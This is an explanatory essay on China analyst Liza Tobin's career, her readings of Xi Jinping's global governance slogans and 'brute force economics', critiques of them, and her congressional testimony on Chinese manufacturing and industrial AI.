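# Liza Tobin on China's technology strategy and the US-China AI competition

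## Career in government and the 2018 essay on Xi Jinping's plans for world order

Liza Tobin is an American China specialist who writes about how Chinese leaders use industry and technology to gain power abroad, and how the United States should respond. She worked for the US government for about fifteen years, starting at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and finishing at the National Security Council (NSC) under Presidents Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Her 2018 essay on the world order that Xi Jinping, China's leader, hopes to build has little to do with chips or artificial intelligence (AI), but it contains her account of what Chinese leaders want power for. In a 2022 essay, she introduced the term "brute force economics" for the policies and tactics Beijing uses to give its chosen firms a dominant share of the world market in strategic sectors. In testimony in 2023 and 2025, she extended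 her argument to manufacturing and AI.

### From the CIA to the White House

Tobin studied China and biblical studies at Gordon College in Massachusetts, took a master's degree at Johns Hopkins, and worked and studied in Nanjing, Xiamen and Nanning, according to USCC's *Liza Tobin*, a biography from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. A résumé under her name on a careers site, Bold.pro's *Liza Tobin*, gives the fullest set of dates. In 2005 she joined a defence contractor, where she found and translated Chinese documents on science, technology and defence. In August 2006 she moved to the CIA as an analyst of East Asian economics and politics, specialising in state-owned companies. From November 2015 to December 2018 the agency lent her to US Indo-Pacific Command, the military headquarters for Asia and the Pacific, to advise its commander on China.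 There she led a year-long project on economic leverage that covered the Belt and Road Initiative, Xi's programme of infrastructure building abroad, and Made in China 2025, a 2015 industrial plan with market-share targets in ten sectors.

Tobin worked at the NSC, the White House body that advises the president on security and coordinates policy across departments, from July 2019 to November 2021. According to SCSP, her next employer, she led work as China director on several strategies and policies covering trade and the economy, climate, military questions and Chinese influence outside the Indo-Pacific. Her résumé, which is her own account of her work, says she co-wrote the *United States Strategic Approach to the PRC*, the Trump administration's 2020 statement of China policy, and reconciled comments on it from 20 departments and agencies. It also says she managed meetings on Biden's review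 of the tariffs on Chinese goods. Because 20 agencies had to accept the 2020 document, it is a poor guide to her own views.

In late 2021 Tobin joined the founding team of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. It publishes recommendations on how the United States can stay ahead in AI and other technologies. She was its Senior Director for Economy until 2025. She is now a managing director at Garnaut Global, a firm that sells advice on geopolitical risk. She is also a senior fellow at the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute, and an adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, according to the CNAS staff page *Liza Tobin*.

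Her views carry weight largely because of this career. She reads party documents in Chinese, and she served in the White House under a Republican and then a Democratic president while US policy towards China was hardening. Her career may also help explain how she writes. She learned her trade by studying open Chinese sources for government clients who wanted to know what a rival intended, and the 2018 essay is the same kind of analysis.

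### Reading the party's slogans

Tobin wrote *Xi's Vision for Transforming Global Governance* while at Indo-Pacific Command, and the *Texas National Security Review* published it in November 2018 with a note that the views were her own. The essay examines a phrase that most Western readers pass over, "community of common destiny for mankind", which the official English version makes even blander as "community of shared future for mankind". Tobin argues that the phrase sums up Beijing's long-term aim of an international environment that suits China's system of government and its rise to global leadership.

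Tobin analyzes what she calls banner terms, the phrases that the Communist Party places at the head of its policy and repeats in speeches, official documents and laws. She asks how high a term ranks and what leaders mean by it. There is good evidence that the community of common destiny ranks high. In October 2017 the party wrote it into its constitution, together with the Belt and Road. In June 2018 Xi urged Chinese diplomats to promote it at the Central Foreign Affairs Work Conference, which the party rarely convenes. Two months later Yang Jiechi, then China's top diplomat, described building the community as the overall goal of the country's foreign affairs work. Tobin draws the term's meaning from two speeches that Xi gave at the United Nations, in New York in 2015 and in Geneva in 2017.

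Most of the ideas predate Xi. In 1954 Premier Zhou Enlai proposed the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, which include respect for sovereignty and non-interference in other states' affairs. Jiang Zemin rejected security based on military alliances in the late 1990s, and in 2005 Hu Jintao proposed a "harmonious world" in which developing countries would have a greater voice. Hu also used the phrase "community of common destiny" before Xi, applying it to relations between China and Taiwan in 2007 and later to China's neighbourhood. Chinese state media credit Xi with making it a global concept in Moscow in 2013.

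According to Tobin, Xi changed the role China claimed for itself in global governance. His predecessors, and Xi himself until the June 2018 conference, had called for China to "actively participate" in reforming global governance. At the conference, he called for China to take an active part in *leading* that reform. Tobin considers the new wording a crucial step and connects it to Xi's belief that China's growing power had made old aspirations more achievable and more urgent.

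### The five dimensions

Xi's two speeches at the UN describe the community in five dimensions: politics, security, development, culture and the environment. For each dimension, Tobin compares the language with Chinese practice and finds that familiar words often don't have their usual meanings.

The clearest case is the political term "democracy". Between states it means equality regardless of regime, more say for developing countries and less dominance by one or a few powers, which in practice means less influence for Washington and its allies. Within states it means consultation under a single ruling party. Tobin points out that these two meanings conflict, since the party denies its rivals at home the equality China demands abroad. The other political element is partnership. By 2017 China had about 90 named partnerships with countries and regional organisations. They carry no treaty obligations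 and do not require a shared ideology, and Beijing offers them as an alternative to American-style alliances. Partners can still come under pressure from Beijing. In January 2018 the Chinese ambassador in London was celebrating a "Golden Era" with Britain. In September a British warship sailed near the Paracel Islands, which China occupies, and the state-run *China Daily* warned that such conduct could prevent a trade deal with Britain after Brexit.

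On security, Xi proposes dialogue between the parties to a conflict, a central role for the UN Security Council, and economic development to remove the causes of terrorism and refugee crises. His scheme leaves out alliances, and Tobin infers that the finished community would have none. She does not expect Beijing to try to overturn US alliances suddenly, because Chinese leaders dislike disorder.

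The passages on development matter most for her later work. Tobin argues that by "opening," Chinese leaders meant a two-way process in which China would first acquire foreign technology and expertise, and later shape the world's rules and standards to fit its needs. US officials took the word to mean that China would gradually adopt international norms. Chinese leaders likewise used "markets" to mean a socialist market economy in which the state controls key sectors. Beijing also wanted a smaller role for the dollar and more say in the rules for newer domains such as cyberspace, the deep sea, the polar regions and outer space.

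Tobin thought US analysts neglected culture. At the UN, Xi said no civilisation was superior to another, then moments later suggested that China had a uniquely peaceful history that qualified it to offer a better model of governance. At home, the party was moving film and the press under its Propaganda Department and holding as many as a million Uighurs in camps in Xinjiang. Tobin left open whether this record foreshadowed how China would act abroad or would ruin its appeal there.

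The environment is the exception, because Xi admitted that growth had damaged it and did not claim that China had a better path. Tobin judged that China's aims came closest to everyone else's in this area, and she recommended that the United States keep cooperating on it even as friction over trade grew.

She predicted that if Beijing achieved all its aims, a network of partnerships centred on China would replace the US system of treaty alliances. Other countries would come to see authoritarian government as better than electoral democracy, and would credit the Communist Party with a new path to prosperity. The prediction about alliances has more direct support, because Xi himself called for partnerships based on "non-alliance". The one about authoritarian government relies more on state media praising China's system, which is weaker evidence because governments routinely praise their own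 systems.

Tobin wanted US analysts to read high-level party texts more closely and identify banner terms early, so that US officials could try to influence the terms and avoid repeating them by accident. She also wanted a broader group of experts from government, business and science to decide how to assess dealings with China. The usual questions, such as whether a firm is private or state-owned, do not reveal the risk when the party extends its influence into private firms and fuses civilian with military industry. Finally, she wanted US diplomats to argue openly against Chinese proposals they found incompatible with a free order, while admitting American failings and keeping that order open to China.

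### From slogan to strategy

The essay is most open to challenge where it infers a strategy from a slogan. Zeng (2020), in *Slogan Politics*, studied three of Xi's foreign policy phrases, including the community of common destiny, and concluded that none was a worked-out plan when Xi launched it. Leaders announce a vague idea with fanfare, and scholars, ministries and local governments then fill it with content, often in conflicting ways and to suit their own interests. The Belt and Road began as a policy for China's neighbours and grew broad enough to justify almost any project. The Chinese scholar Yan (2015), in *Generalization of Diplomatic Concepts Harms the World's Understanding of China*, had already complained that people were stretching such concepts too far.

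Zeng's account weakens one part of Tobin's evidence. He argues that a leader's slogan also works as a loyalty test, since officials repeat it to show that they support him. If so, Yang Jiechi's praise for the phrase, and perhaps even its place in the constitution, reflect Xi's authority inside the party as well as foreign policy. But Zeng still thinks the primary function of such slogans is to declare an intention. Tobin's advice to catch banner terms early makes sense only if their meaning is loose at first, as Zeng argues. The two disagree about how coherent a slogan becomes later.

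Jessica Chen Weiss, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins, starts from a different premise. In a Stanford talk summarised in APARC's *A World Safe for Autocracy*, she argued that the party's foremost concern is its own survival at home, which depends on sovereignty, security and development. These goals compete, and local governments and industries contest them, so China is unyielding on Taiwan but flexible on matters such as UN peacekeeping. It works with foreign governments whatever their politics, and it has limited its support for Russia's war in Ukraine because it fears sanctions. She accepts that China's success may make autocracy more attractive, but argues that Beijing's strategy does not depend on defeating democracy elsewhere.

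Tobin and Weiss both describe an order that would be safe for China's own system, but they disagree about how much of the outside world has to change before the party feels safe, which matters for policy. Weiss sees room for a truce in which each side stops trying to influence how other societies govern themselves, and she warns that outside pressure on the issues most central to the party tends to backfire. Tobin wants Americans to argue back in public. *China's Threat to Global Democracy*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, supports Tobin's side by arguing that foreign policy is at root an attempt to make the world safe for one's own way of life, so it is odd to accept that ideology drives Washington but deny that it drives Beijing. That seems right, though a government can want a safer world for itself without wanting other countries to adopt its system.

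Other scholars have used a method similar to Tobin's and reached the opposite result, which is a harder problem for her approach. For *What Does China Want?*, Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) drew on 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches and found that China is a status quo power, more concerned with stability at home than with expansion. They tracked three expressions: "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West" and "no intention to replace the United States". In their introduction, which appears under the same title in Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese politics, they report little mention of ambitions for global leadership and deny that the party offers its socialism as a model for the world. Pekingnology adds a criticism that also bears on Tobin's work, that analysts often treat Beijing's harsh statements as sincere and its peaceful ones as deceit without a principle for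 telling them apart.

Tobin does check words against conduct; she doubts China's promise to respect small countries because China has punished small countries. Four letters replying to the study, collected in *The Challenge of Studying What China Wants* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026), attack its approach. In one of them, Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall argue that counting how often words appear can miss crucial evidence, because Chinese officials usually criticise the United States through euphemisms. Another point in the correspondence is that China's tolerance for risk has grown with its capabilities, even if its goals have stayed the same. The verb Tobin noticed in 2018 shows the problem with counting. Xi's one sentence to his diplomats about leading the reform of global governance would barely register in a count of 12,000 articles. It could still matter a great deal, depending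 on what Chinese leaders went on to do.

### The global initiatives and the 2026 speech on AI

Xi later launched four initiatives, which Modern Diplomacy's *Together for Tomorrow* sets out: the Global Development Initiative in 2021, the Global Security Initiative in 2022, the Global Civilization Initiative in 2023 and the Global Governance Initiative on 1 September 2025. They correspond closely to the development, security, culture and politics of Tobin's essay; only the environment lacks its own initiative. Foreign Minister Wang Yi explicitly linked the newest initiative to the older phrase by putting both into the title of an article, Wang (2025), in *Deeply Understanding the Major Historical Significance of the Global Governance Initiative*, which presents the initiative as a way to rally support for the community. The slogan gained content after its launch, consistent with Zeng's account,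 but it did not fade or drift beyond recognition, as a strict reading of that account might have suggested it would.

The 2025 initiative also supports Tobin's reading of the verb. Xi urged China to be a "participant, advocate, and leader" in a period of revolutionary change in international power, as Kwok (2025), in *Beijing's Latest Global Leadership Bid*, reports. Chinese officials attached to it the reform of the dollar-based monetary system and new rules for AI, space and the deep sea, much the same list as in 2018. They insist that they want to strengthen existing institutions. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Concept Paper on the Global Governance Initiative* (2025) opens with praise for the UN and the order around it, which fits the picture of a status quo power well enough. Kwok is unconvinced, and points to new bodies under strong Chinese influence, such as a mediation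 organisation in Hong Kong. (Kwok's article appeared with the Jamestown Foundation, where Tobin is a fellow, so it is not a wholly independent check on her.)

Tobin wrote that the vision's success would depend largely on other countries. The security initiative has gone furthest in Africa, where China has set up joint law-enforcement centres and promised to train 6,000 senior military officers by 2027. Dozens of governments and organisations have endorsed the 2025 initiative, including Slovakia, a NATO member, which suggests that an endorsement requires little commitment and need not weaken an alliance. Kwok also finds that China has had comparatively little success in getting its preferred language into UN resolutions and treaties.

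AI has become one of the main areas in which to watch this contest. On 17 July 2026 Xi attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time, according to the German broadcaster DW. In his speech there, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), he made four recommendations that closely follow the old scheme. On development, he asked for open-source AI and shared innovation. On security, he wanted AI to remain under human control and opposed "overstretching the national security concept", a phrase interpreted in The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* (2026) as aimed at US restrictions on technology. On culture, he asked that AI respect the diversity of civilisations. On governance, he asked countries to recognise the UN's important role, coordinate their technical standards and help developing countries build their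 own AI abilities.

The phrase "community with a shared future" does not appear in the speech. An analyst who searched only for that slogan would have missed one of the fullest recent statements of the programme behind it. This supports Tobin's account of the programme's content, but it is also a reason not to rely too heavily on any single phrase. The tone is also milder than her predictions might suggest. Xi did not attack alliances by name or claim that socialism produces better AI.

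Michigan Public's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) reports that the day before Xi called for a greater global effort on AI, 29 countries, including Pakistan, Russia and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes over five years, cooperation centres with six regional and international groupings, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. This is the pattern Tobin described, in which China offers practical help to poorer states through a body it hosts and claims to speak for the developing world.

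There is a less ambitious explanation for some of it. The law professor Henry Gao, quoted in The Strategist, argues that China still needs foreign chips, talent and research, so a call for openness serves its immediate interests whatever its long-term vision. The Strategist, which is generally wary of Beijing, also casts doubt on whether many states will follow China's lead on rules. It cites the treaty on weapons in outer space that China and Russia drafted in 2008 and revised in 2014, which attracted few supporters. Fortune (2026) reports that China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI development and governance after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. In 2018 Tobin singled out only one of the five dimensions, the environment, for cooperation between the two countries.

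## Tobin's account of how China captures strategic industries

Tobin's 2018 essay describes the world order that Xi wants. *China's Brute Force Economics*, which she published in the *Texas National Security Review* in December 2022, examines the industrial power that could help him get it. It grew out of a difficulty she had at the NSC, which she had left a year earlier. Officials could list the things China was doing to foreign companies, but they had no good name for these practices as a whole and could not say how much of China's success they explained.

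### The problem of finding a name

Tobin found economic terms such as "market failure" and "trade distortions" far too weak. "Mercantilism", the old term for policies that protect home industries and push exports to build a state's wealth and power, came closer, but it does not cover the crimes officials saw, including the theft of trade secrets by hackers and paid insiders. Officials also tended to work on subsidies, theft and closed markets separately, and Tobin thought they missed how much each made the others more effective.

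Separating the fair causes of Chinese firms' success from the unfair ones was harder still. China had freed its entrepreneurs, opened to trade after decades of near-isolation, and invested heavily in infrastructure for manufacturing. It was also very big. All of this helps a Chinese firm beat an American one, whether or not the Chinese firm also has subsidies or stolen designs. Tobin (2025), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, added that this mix of causes had slowed Washington's response, because American officials respect a strong competitor and hesitated to do anything that might look like holding China back.

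Tobin calls Beijing's methods of winning world markets for its national champions "brute force economics." By national champions, she means companies that act to advance government policy. She credits the words "brute force" to Erik Britton of Fathom Consulting, and uses "brute" to refer to the methods' force, ruthlessness and scale.

Tobin uses "force" to mean that a foreign company competes with the whole party-state, which includes the Communist Party and the government, military, courts and state firms it directs. Chinese law obliges even private companies to help with security and intelligence work if the state requires it. In return, a favoured company can count on state money, and sometimes on stolen technology or threats from diplomats. The courts offer foreign rivals little protection because they answer to the party.

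Ruthlessness is Beijing's disregard for the harm its methods do to other countries. Tobin's evidence for this is mostly theft. Her largest figure, up to $600 billion a year in losses to the US economy, is the upper end of an American commission's estimate. Scale matters because only China can combine these methods with the world's second-largest economy and a market of 1.4 billion consumers that it can close to foreigners. In 2022, forecasters expected the Chinese app TikTok to earn nearly $6 billion from advertising in the United States, while China blocked Meta's platforms.

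An anonymous reviewer of the essay pointed out that these policies had historical precedents, calling them a variant of neomercantilism made more potent by the size of China's economy and the state's ability to direct companies. Tobin quotes the comment in an endnote and agrees with it. Robert Atkinson, who heads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, had already written of "innovation mercantilism". ITIF's *The Missing Piece in America's Strategy for Techno-Economic Rivalry With China* (2023) records that when he and Tobin wrote together the following year, they used both terms for one set of tactics. Many states have subsidised and protected their industries, so the claim that China's approach is new rests on the size of its economy and the state's control over companies.

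### Comparative and absolute advantage

Tobin's economic argument depends on two textbook ideas. A country has an absolute advantage in a good if its workers can make more of it than foreign workers can. It has a comparative advantage if it gives up less of other goods to make that good than other countries do. Suppose that in a year an American worker can build 4 turbines or grow 8 tonnes of wheat, and a Chinese worker can build 1 turbine or grow 4 tonnes. The Americans have an absolute advantage in both. But to build a turbine, the Americans give up 2 tonnes of wheat and the Chinese give up 4, so the Americans have a comparative advantage in turbines and the Chinese have one in wheat.

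If each country has 100 workers, split evenly between building turbines and growing wheat, together they produce 250 turbines and 600 tonnes of wheat. If all the Chinese workers farm instead, while 70 Americans build turbines and 30 farm, output rises to 280 turbines and 640 tonnes. If China then trades 180 tonnes of wheat for 60 American turbines, each country has more of both goods than before. This reasoning lay behind American support for China's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001. President Bill Clinton predicted that the United States could export products without exporting jobs.

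Tobin accepts the theory but thinks Beijing pursues absolute advantage for China at the expense of total welfare. In the example, Beijing might want a turbine industry at any price and subsidise its factories so that they can sell a turbine for 1.5 tonnes of wheat. American factories can't match that, so they close. China gets the industry, but the world is poorer because making each turbine now means giving up 4 tonnes of wheat instead of 2. Tobin uses "absolute advantage" loosely to mean something closer to being the dominant producer, whereas the textbook term describes productivity.

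The Americans get turbines for 1.5 tonnes instead of 2, and Chinese taxpayers cover the difference. If nothing else followed, the subsidy would simply be a gift from China to its customers. Tobin's argument depends on what happens later. When factories close, skilled workers scatter, so the industry can't easily restart. Innovators outside China earn less and have less to spend on research. A supplier without rivals can also threaten to stop selling.

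Firms' costs also usually fall with practice. If Chinese factories eventually learn to build a turbine for less than 2 tonnes of wheat, their advantage is real and they no longer need the subsidy. Fair and unfair causes would then both have contributed to the same turbine, which was the NSC's original problem.

### Telecoms, wind and solar

In the cases the essay describes, Beijing first restricts foreign access to its home market and funds domestic firms. Those firms obtain foreign technology through theft or because Beijing makes foreign companies hand it over as a condition of entry. They expand production well beyond what China can use and sell abroad at prices that rivals can't match. Once the rivals have closed or sold their businesses, buyers depend on China.

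Huawei, which became the world's leading seller of telecoms equipment, comes closest to the full sequence. Tobin cites a 2019 *Wall Street Journal* estimate of $75 billion in state support, along with barriers to foreign rivals in China and decades of theft and racketeering. This help let Huawei undercut its competitors. When Western governments considered keeping it out of their 5G networks, Chinese diplomats and state media threatened retaliation, including against Germany and Sweden. Tobin treats the theft and racketeering as established, but her endnote cites a report of charges that US prosecutors brought in 2020, which are weaker evidence than a verdict. The $75 billion figure is also not evidence of how Huawei would have done without the support.

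AMSC, a Massachusetts company, supplied technology for wind turbines. Its biggest customer was the Chinese turbine maker Sinovel, which paid a former AMSC employee to copy AMSC's software, according to the law firm Orrick. Tan (2018), in *Sinovel to Pay More Than $50 Million in Trade-Secrets Case*, reports that prosecutors said Sinovel wanted to avoid paying $800 million it had agreed to spend on AMSC's technology. AMSC lost almost 700 jobs, more than half its workforce, and over $1 billion in shareholder value. The theft dated from 2011, but a US jury did not convict Sinovel until January 2018. In July the court fined Sinovel $1.5 million, the legal maximum, and ordered it to pay AMSC $57.5 million, a sum the companies had already agreed on.

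Tobin is surely right that this came too late for AMSC. The penalty was also small compared with the loss. She then cites the growth in China's wind turbine exports from $2.9 billion in 2017 to $7.2 billion in 2021, which suggests a link to the theft. That link is weak, because software stolen from one firm in 2011 explains little about a whole industry's exports a decade later. The essay also offers no evidence that Beijing ordered the theft. The case is better evidence of a Chinese company's ruthlessness and of slow justice than of a state plan.

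Solar power is the best example of the last two steps, underpricing and dependence. Americans invented the technology and were the first to sell it. Beijing made it a priority in its 2006 plan for science and technology, and Chinese firms had foreign technology, generous state support and preferential treatment at home. China's share of world solar cell production rose from 7 per cent in 2005 to more than 80 per cent, an output over twice what the country needed. Prices fell, and many American and European makers closed.

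Tobin argues that the harm went beyond those firms. She cites David Hart, who found in work also published by ITIF that below-market prices discouraged foreign companies from trying other kinds of solar technology, so the world probably has fewer of them today. Much of the world's polysilicon, the raw material for most panels, comes from Xinjiang, where the government uses forced labour. Buyers therefore have to choose between installing solar power quickly and avoiding forced labour. The essay leaves out the benefit to those buyers, who got far cheaper panels. A full account would weigh that gain against the closed factories and the lost research.

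Tobin covers two other industries, shipbuilding and security scanners, more briefly. State support for Chinese shipping and shipbuilding totalled about $132 billion between 2010 and 2018, and China's share of world shipbuilding rose from roughly 10 per cent in 2002 to about half in 2021. Nuctech, a state-owned maker of scanners for ports and airports, underbid foreign rivals by 30 to 50 per cent and won contracts in 26 of the 27 EU member states. The US government barred Nuctech from American airports in 2014. In 2020 it restricted exports to the company on the grounds that its scanners were poor at detecting nuclear material.

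Rare earths, the metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons, provide the clearest later evidence that dependence gives Beijing leverage. Tobin warned in 2022 that China had repeatedly threatened to cut off supplies to the United States. According to Opinión Global's *The Fault Lines in China's Power*, China later did restrict them. At a meeting in South Korea in late 2025, Trump walked back tariffs and shelved port fees aimed at China's shipbuilders, and in return Beijing suspended its restrictions for a year.

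### How much Beijing spends

To show how far China outspends its rivals, Tobin cites an estimate that it spent $248 billion on industrial policy, meaning government support for chosen firms or sectors. The 2022 essay gives the period only as "a single year". Her 2025 testimony cites the essay but gives the year as 2022. The original source, *Red Ink* (DiPippo, Mazzocco and Kennedy, 2022), gives the figure for 2019. That study was done for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) with funding from the US State Department.

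The wrong date matters because Tobin told the commission that China's spending in 2022 "dwarfed comparable U.S. and European efforts". The CSIS data can't support that comparison because they stop before the American subsidy laws of 2022, one of which put $52 billion into semiconductors.

In 2019 China did spend much more than the United States on supporting its industries. DiPippo and colleagues added up direct subsidies, tax breaks, research support, cheap credit, state investment funds and a few items found only in China, such as land sold below its market price. The total was 1.73 per cent of China's GDP. Without those China-only items, the comparable figure is 1.48 per cent, or about $212 billion, against 0.39 per cent, or $84 billion, for the United States. South Korea had the next highest share after China, at 0.67 per cent.

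Some of this money can't be observed directly. The largest item, about $74 billion, is an estimate of what state-owned firms save by borrowing more cheaply than other companies. The authors call their total conservative because it omits government purchasing and subsidies to private companies not listed on a stock exchange. The Wire China reports that Kennedy, one of the authors, later loosened the assumptions and got 4.9 per cent of GDP, or about $700 billion a year. That is nearly three times the published figure.

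Chinese subsidies are hard to measure, partly because Beijing's subsidy reports to the WTO are patchy. According to CEPII (2023), a French economic research centre, only since 2018 have the reports covered local governments, which do most of China's public spending. American spending is hard to count too. Kennedy, in *The Resurgence and Proliferation of Industrial Policy*, lists protective tariffs and the 2022 subsidy laws among the items missing from the US total.

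Chinese officials argue that their support for industry isn't so different from other governments', as The Wall Street Journal (2022) reported when the CSIS study appeared. The study contradicts them on the amount, at least for 2019. It does not assess whether the money worked, and it expressly leaves open whether industrial policy helps or harms.

### The missing jobs

The essay also says that the growing trade deficit with China cost the United States 3.7 million manufacturing jobs between 2001 and 2018. This misstates its source. In *Growing China Trade Deficit Cost 3.7 Million American Jobs*, written for the Economic Policy Institute, Scott and Mokhiber count 3.7 million jobs of all kinds, 2.8 million of them in manufacturing.

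The method tends to produce a high number. 24/7 Wall St.'s *The US Trade Deficit With China Has Cost 3.4 Million US Jobs* (2018), describing an earlier edition, explains that the institute estimates how many workers it takes to make America's exports to China and how many it would take to make its imports from China at home. It counts the difference as jobs lost, assuming everything else stays equal. But some of those goods would otherwise have come from Mexico or Vietnam, and some displaced workers found other work.

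In *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* (2016), Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues instead compared industries and places with more and less exposure to Chinese imports. They estimated losses of 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs across all sectors between 1999 and 2011. The two results cover different periods, so they conflict less than they seem to, and the losses were large by either estimate.

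Both numbers include jobs lost to ordinary competition from a poor country with low wages, which the theory of comparative advantage would predict, so neither measures brute force economics. Tobin cites better evidence for her point almost in passing. Xiao Cen, Vyacheslav Fos and Wei Jiang found that when China's five-year plans targeted and subsidised a sector, the corresponding American sector tended to have fewer new firms and lower output, employment and earnings. This is a correlation, but it concerns the policies she is writing about.

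### Where the method fails

Tobin examines in detail only industries where China did well. She admits that ambitious goals do not guarantee success and that heavy spending has led to waste, and she says the complexity of semiconductors has held Beijing back in some areas. But if Beijing backs many industries and a study looks only at the winners, subsidies will seem to work every time.

The economist Barry Naughton, who testified alongside Tobin at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on Made in China 2025* (2025), compared the successes and failures of Chinese industrial policy. He found that it works best where new firms can enter cheaply and many compete, as in batteries, solar panels and electric vehicles. Subsidies draw in ambitious founders, who build too many factories, and many of the firms lose money. The few that survive are very good at expanding production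 and cutting costs, and they become national champions only after coming through this competition.

The approach works much less well where a government has to build a large, intricate business from scratch. China has repeatedly failed to create big national champions in chipmaking, where a modern factory needs a huge range of equipment, exact coordination and know-how gained only by doing the work. Kyle Chan of Princeton told the same hearing that civil aviation poses similar obstacles, and that decades of effort there have brought less success than in other industries.

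Naughton gives more weight than Tobin to markets and skill. He thinks many of China's industrial successes owe more to its entrepreneurs than to its planners, whose useful contribution was to educate people and keep policy steady. Even electric vehicles, the most prominent success, had about sixteen years of support before anyone could tell whether it would work, and mistakes in that time cost tens of billions of dollars. His account seriously qualifies the idea of brute force. If money, protection and theft were enough, China should have succeeded in chips and airliners as it did in solar panels.

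Naughton's account does not refute Tobin's. She grants that entrepreneurs and infrastructure matter, and he told the commission that the challenge to American industry and security was unprecedented. They differ on how much weight to give each factor. Naughton's pattern is also more useful for prediction, because it suggests which industries China is likely to capture next.

### Overcapacity as weakness and as weapon

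Other critics accept that Beijing spends vast sums but think it is hurting itself. The economist Dan Mitchell, a longstanding opponent of industrial policy, argues this in *China's Self-Sabotaging Industrial Policy and Lessons for America* (2026), drawing on a study by the International Monetary Fund. Naughton was more specific, telling the commission that replacing good, cheap imports with domestic parts is expensive, and that the drive to become a manufacturing superpower makes it harder for China to deal with its housing crisis and strained public finances. He expected the waste to grow because, since about 2020, officials had become impatient with markets and were organising companies and research institutes from above.

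Chan's testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission explains how the waste affects other countries. Strong incentives lead Chinese firms to overinvest and then fight price wars, which Beijing deplores as "vicious competition" and tries to restrain. Prices and volumes on world markets then swing so much that private foreign firms struggle to survive. Tobin presents underpricing as part of a long-term strategy, but in Chan's account some of it is a by-product that Beijing does not entirely want. The effect on foreign firms is much the same either way, but the difference matters to governments deciding how to respond, because Beijing has its own reasons to curb underpricing caused by price wars but no reason to curb underpricing that is part of a successful strategy.

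Tobin replies that a country can waste a great deal of money and still dominate the sectors it cares about. In 2022 she wrote that the laws of economics must eventually catch up with China, but nobody could predict when. By 2025 growth had slowed and the property sector was in trouble, but Tobin argued that China, as the world's second-largest economy, could still direct enormous resources at its chosen targets. Naughton largely agrees with her about China's motive. He thinks Chinese leaders care more about strategic advantage than cost.

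The reply is persuasive for industries China already leads, since a solar factory remains even if the local government that paid for it is in debt. For industries where China is still behind, the reply assumes that spending will eventually succeed, and the record in chipmaking gives some reason to doubt that. It is also hard to test, because without a date for the reckoning, anyone can say it is still to come.

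The strategy is limited partly by how much of China's surplus other countries will buy. When a commissioner asked why Beijing expected the world to keep absorbing the surplus, Tobin answered that Beijing had got away with this for twenty years and would continue until several large economies put up barriers together. Naughton thought Beijing had already miscalculated, though the evidence he gave was thin because it covered only one year. He pointed out that Chinese exports of electric vehicles had not grown in 2024 because countries were refusing them.

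## Tobin's testimony on China's manufacturing and AI ambitions

Tobin gave her account of Chinese industry to Congress in 2023 and to its China advisers in 2025. On 26 July 2023 the House Select Committee on the CCP held a hearing on how the United States could keep its lead in critical technologies. According to the committee's transcript, *Commanding Heights* (2023), the investor Josh Wolfe, the former counterintelligence chief William Evanina and the technology analyst Lindsay Gorman spoke as witnesses. Tobin, then at SCSP, sent a written statement, which the committee's *Witness Testimony* (2023) lists with six others. Her later testimony refers readers to that statement for more on Chinese plans and strategies.

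On 6 February 2025, Tobin testified in person before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission at its hearing on Made in China 2025. She told the commissioners that if they took away one idea, it should be "industrial AI".

### Why manufacturing comes first

Tobin starts with China's share of world manufacturing output, which rose from about 9 per cent in 2001 to 35 per cent in 2020, when the United States had 12 per cent, Japan 6 and Germany 4. She argues that whoever controls production also influences how a technology develops, which inventions reach mass production and who can obtain them. Factory workers keep finding better ways to make things, so a country that manufactures other people's inventions gradually learns to innovate. David Lin, a former SCSP colleague of hers, gave the commission the recent example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had taken American advances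 in language models and made them cheaper and faster.

Tobin thinks AI raises the stakes because it is moving into physical industry. She asked the commissioners to imagine someone who cannot code using an iPad to design a drone part and getting it into production within days. A country with modern factories can use such tools at once. The United States has the software, but only 12 per cent of its factories use advanced robotics, and many smaller manufacturers struggle to pay for upgrades. Tobin concludes that a country could lead in software and still lose the next industrial revolution. The United States might also be unable to sustain a long war, because its arms makers depend on China for rare earths, electronics and some materials in explosives.

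The 35 per cent figure comes from Baldwin's *China is the world's sole manufacturing superpower*. It is a share of gross output, meaning everything manufacturers sell. Value added subtracts what they spend on parts and materials. Suppose a Chinese firm makes parts from scratch and sells them for $80 to a Chinese phone maker, which sells the finished phone for $100. The two firms' gross output is $180, but their value added is $100, because the parts count in both firms' sales. An American firm that makes a $100 device entirely in-house has $100 of gross output and $100 of value added. If these were the world's only manufacturers, China would have 64 per cent of gross output but half of value added.

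China's share of world manufacturing in 2020 was three times the American share by gross output and almost twice by value added. The gap is larger by gross output because China specialises in industries, such as electronics, that buy many of their parts from other firms. Baldwin also found that the United States relied on Chinese production about three times as much as China relied on American production, though China depended more on sales to the United States than the United States did on sales to China.

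The trend supports Tobin less. Baldwin (2025) reports in *Is China Still the World's Sole Manufacturing Superpower After Covid?* that China's share climbed quickly until about 2015 and then levelled off. Between 2020 and 2022 it fell by almost a percentage point, while the American share rose by nearly half a point. One commissioner at the hearing cited a UN projection that China would have 45 per cent of world manufacturing value added by 2030, which would require a sharp break from this pattern.

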